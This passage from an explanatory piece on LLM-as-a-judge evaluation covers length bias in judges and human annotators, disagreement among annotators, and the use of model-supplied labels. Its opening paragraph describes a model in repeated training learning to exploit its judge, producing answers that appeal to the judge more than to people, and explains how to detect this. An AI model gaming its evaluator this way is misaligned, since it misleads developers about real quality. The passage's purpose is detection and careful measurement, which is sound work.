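Old human judgments can't show whether the model has learned to exploit the judge, because they don't cover its new answers. Checking this requires people to compare some of the new answers with the starting model's. If the judge prefers the new answers 65% of the time and people prefer them 52% of the time, most of the apparent improvement comes from answers that appeal to the judge more than to people. The prompts and human answers can stay the same in every round.

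### Whose taste do the labels record?

All these corrections treat human verdicts as the truth, but people can have the same biases as model judges. Always picking the longer answer matched 65.1% of the Chatbot Arena votes that Chang and colleagues sampled, but only 43.1% of the annotators' verdicts in HREF, by Lyu and colleagues. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Lyu and colleagues included ties and deliberately balanced longer and shorter answers. They also hired annotators who had passed a test, and gave them written guidelines. Still, the gap suggests that how much people prefer longer answers depends on who is judging and which answers they see.

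If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the annotators pick it 65% of the time, correcting the judge to match them makes its length bias worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that training a judge on human verdicts has the same problem. A developer can therefore test human verdicts for bias toward length and formatting before using them, in the same way as a judge's verdicts.

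People also often disagree with each other. In HREF, one annotator's verdict matched the most common verdict of the other three 67.0% of the time overall and 62.6% on brainstorming. In the human check by Awuni and colleagues, the two annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs, even after the researchers excluded a third annotator under quality rules set in advance.

Random disagreement among people makes the corrected average less precise but doesn't bias it. A judge can't match human verdicts closely when people don't match one another, so the correction saves the fewest labels on open-ended writing, where style matters most. One verdict on each of 400 pairs usually gives a better estimate of an average than four verdicts on each of 100 pairs. But a developer needs repeated verdicts on at least some pairs to tell ordinary disagreement from a judge's error. Most existing datasets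 have only one verdict per item, according to *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025).

Human labels are expensive, so developers are tempted to have a model supply some of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that people scored only 15 of its 54 test items, and that a model calibrated on their scores labeled the other 39. Those 39 labels can't reveal a bias that the labeling model shares with the judge.

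A fixed set also gets harder to extend over time. *EuroExec* (2026), which used human experts to grade models on executive decisions, notes that a different group of evaluators would produce different numbers and that the original experts become harder to reach. In repeated training, a change of annotators between rounds could look like a change in the model. To tell which changed, the developer can have the new annotators judge some of the old pairs again. If they prefer longer answers in pairs where the original annotators did not, the difference comes from the annotators, not the model.
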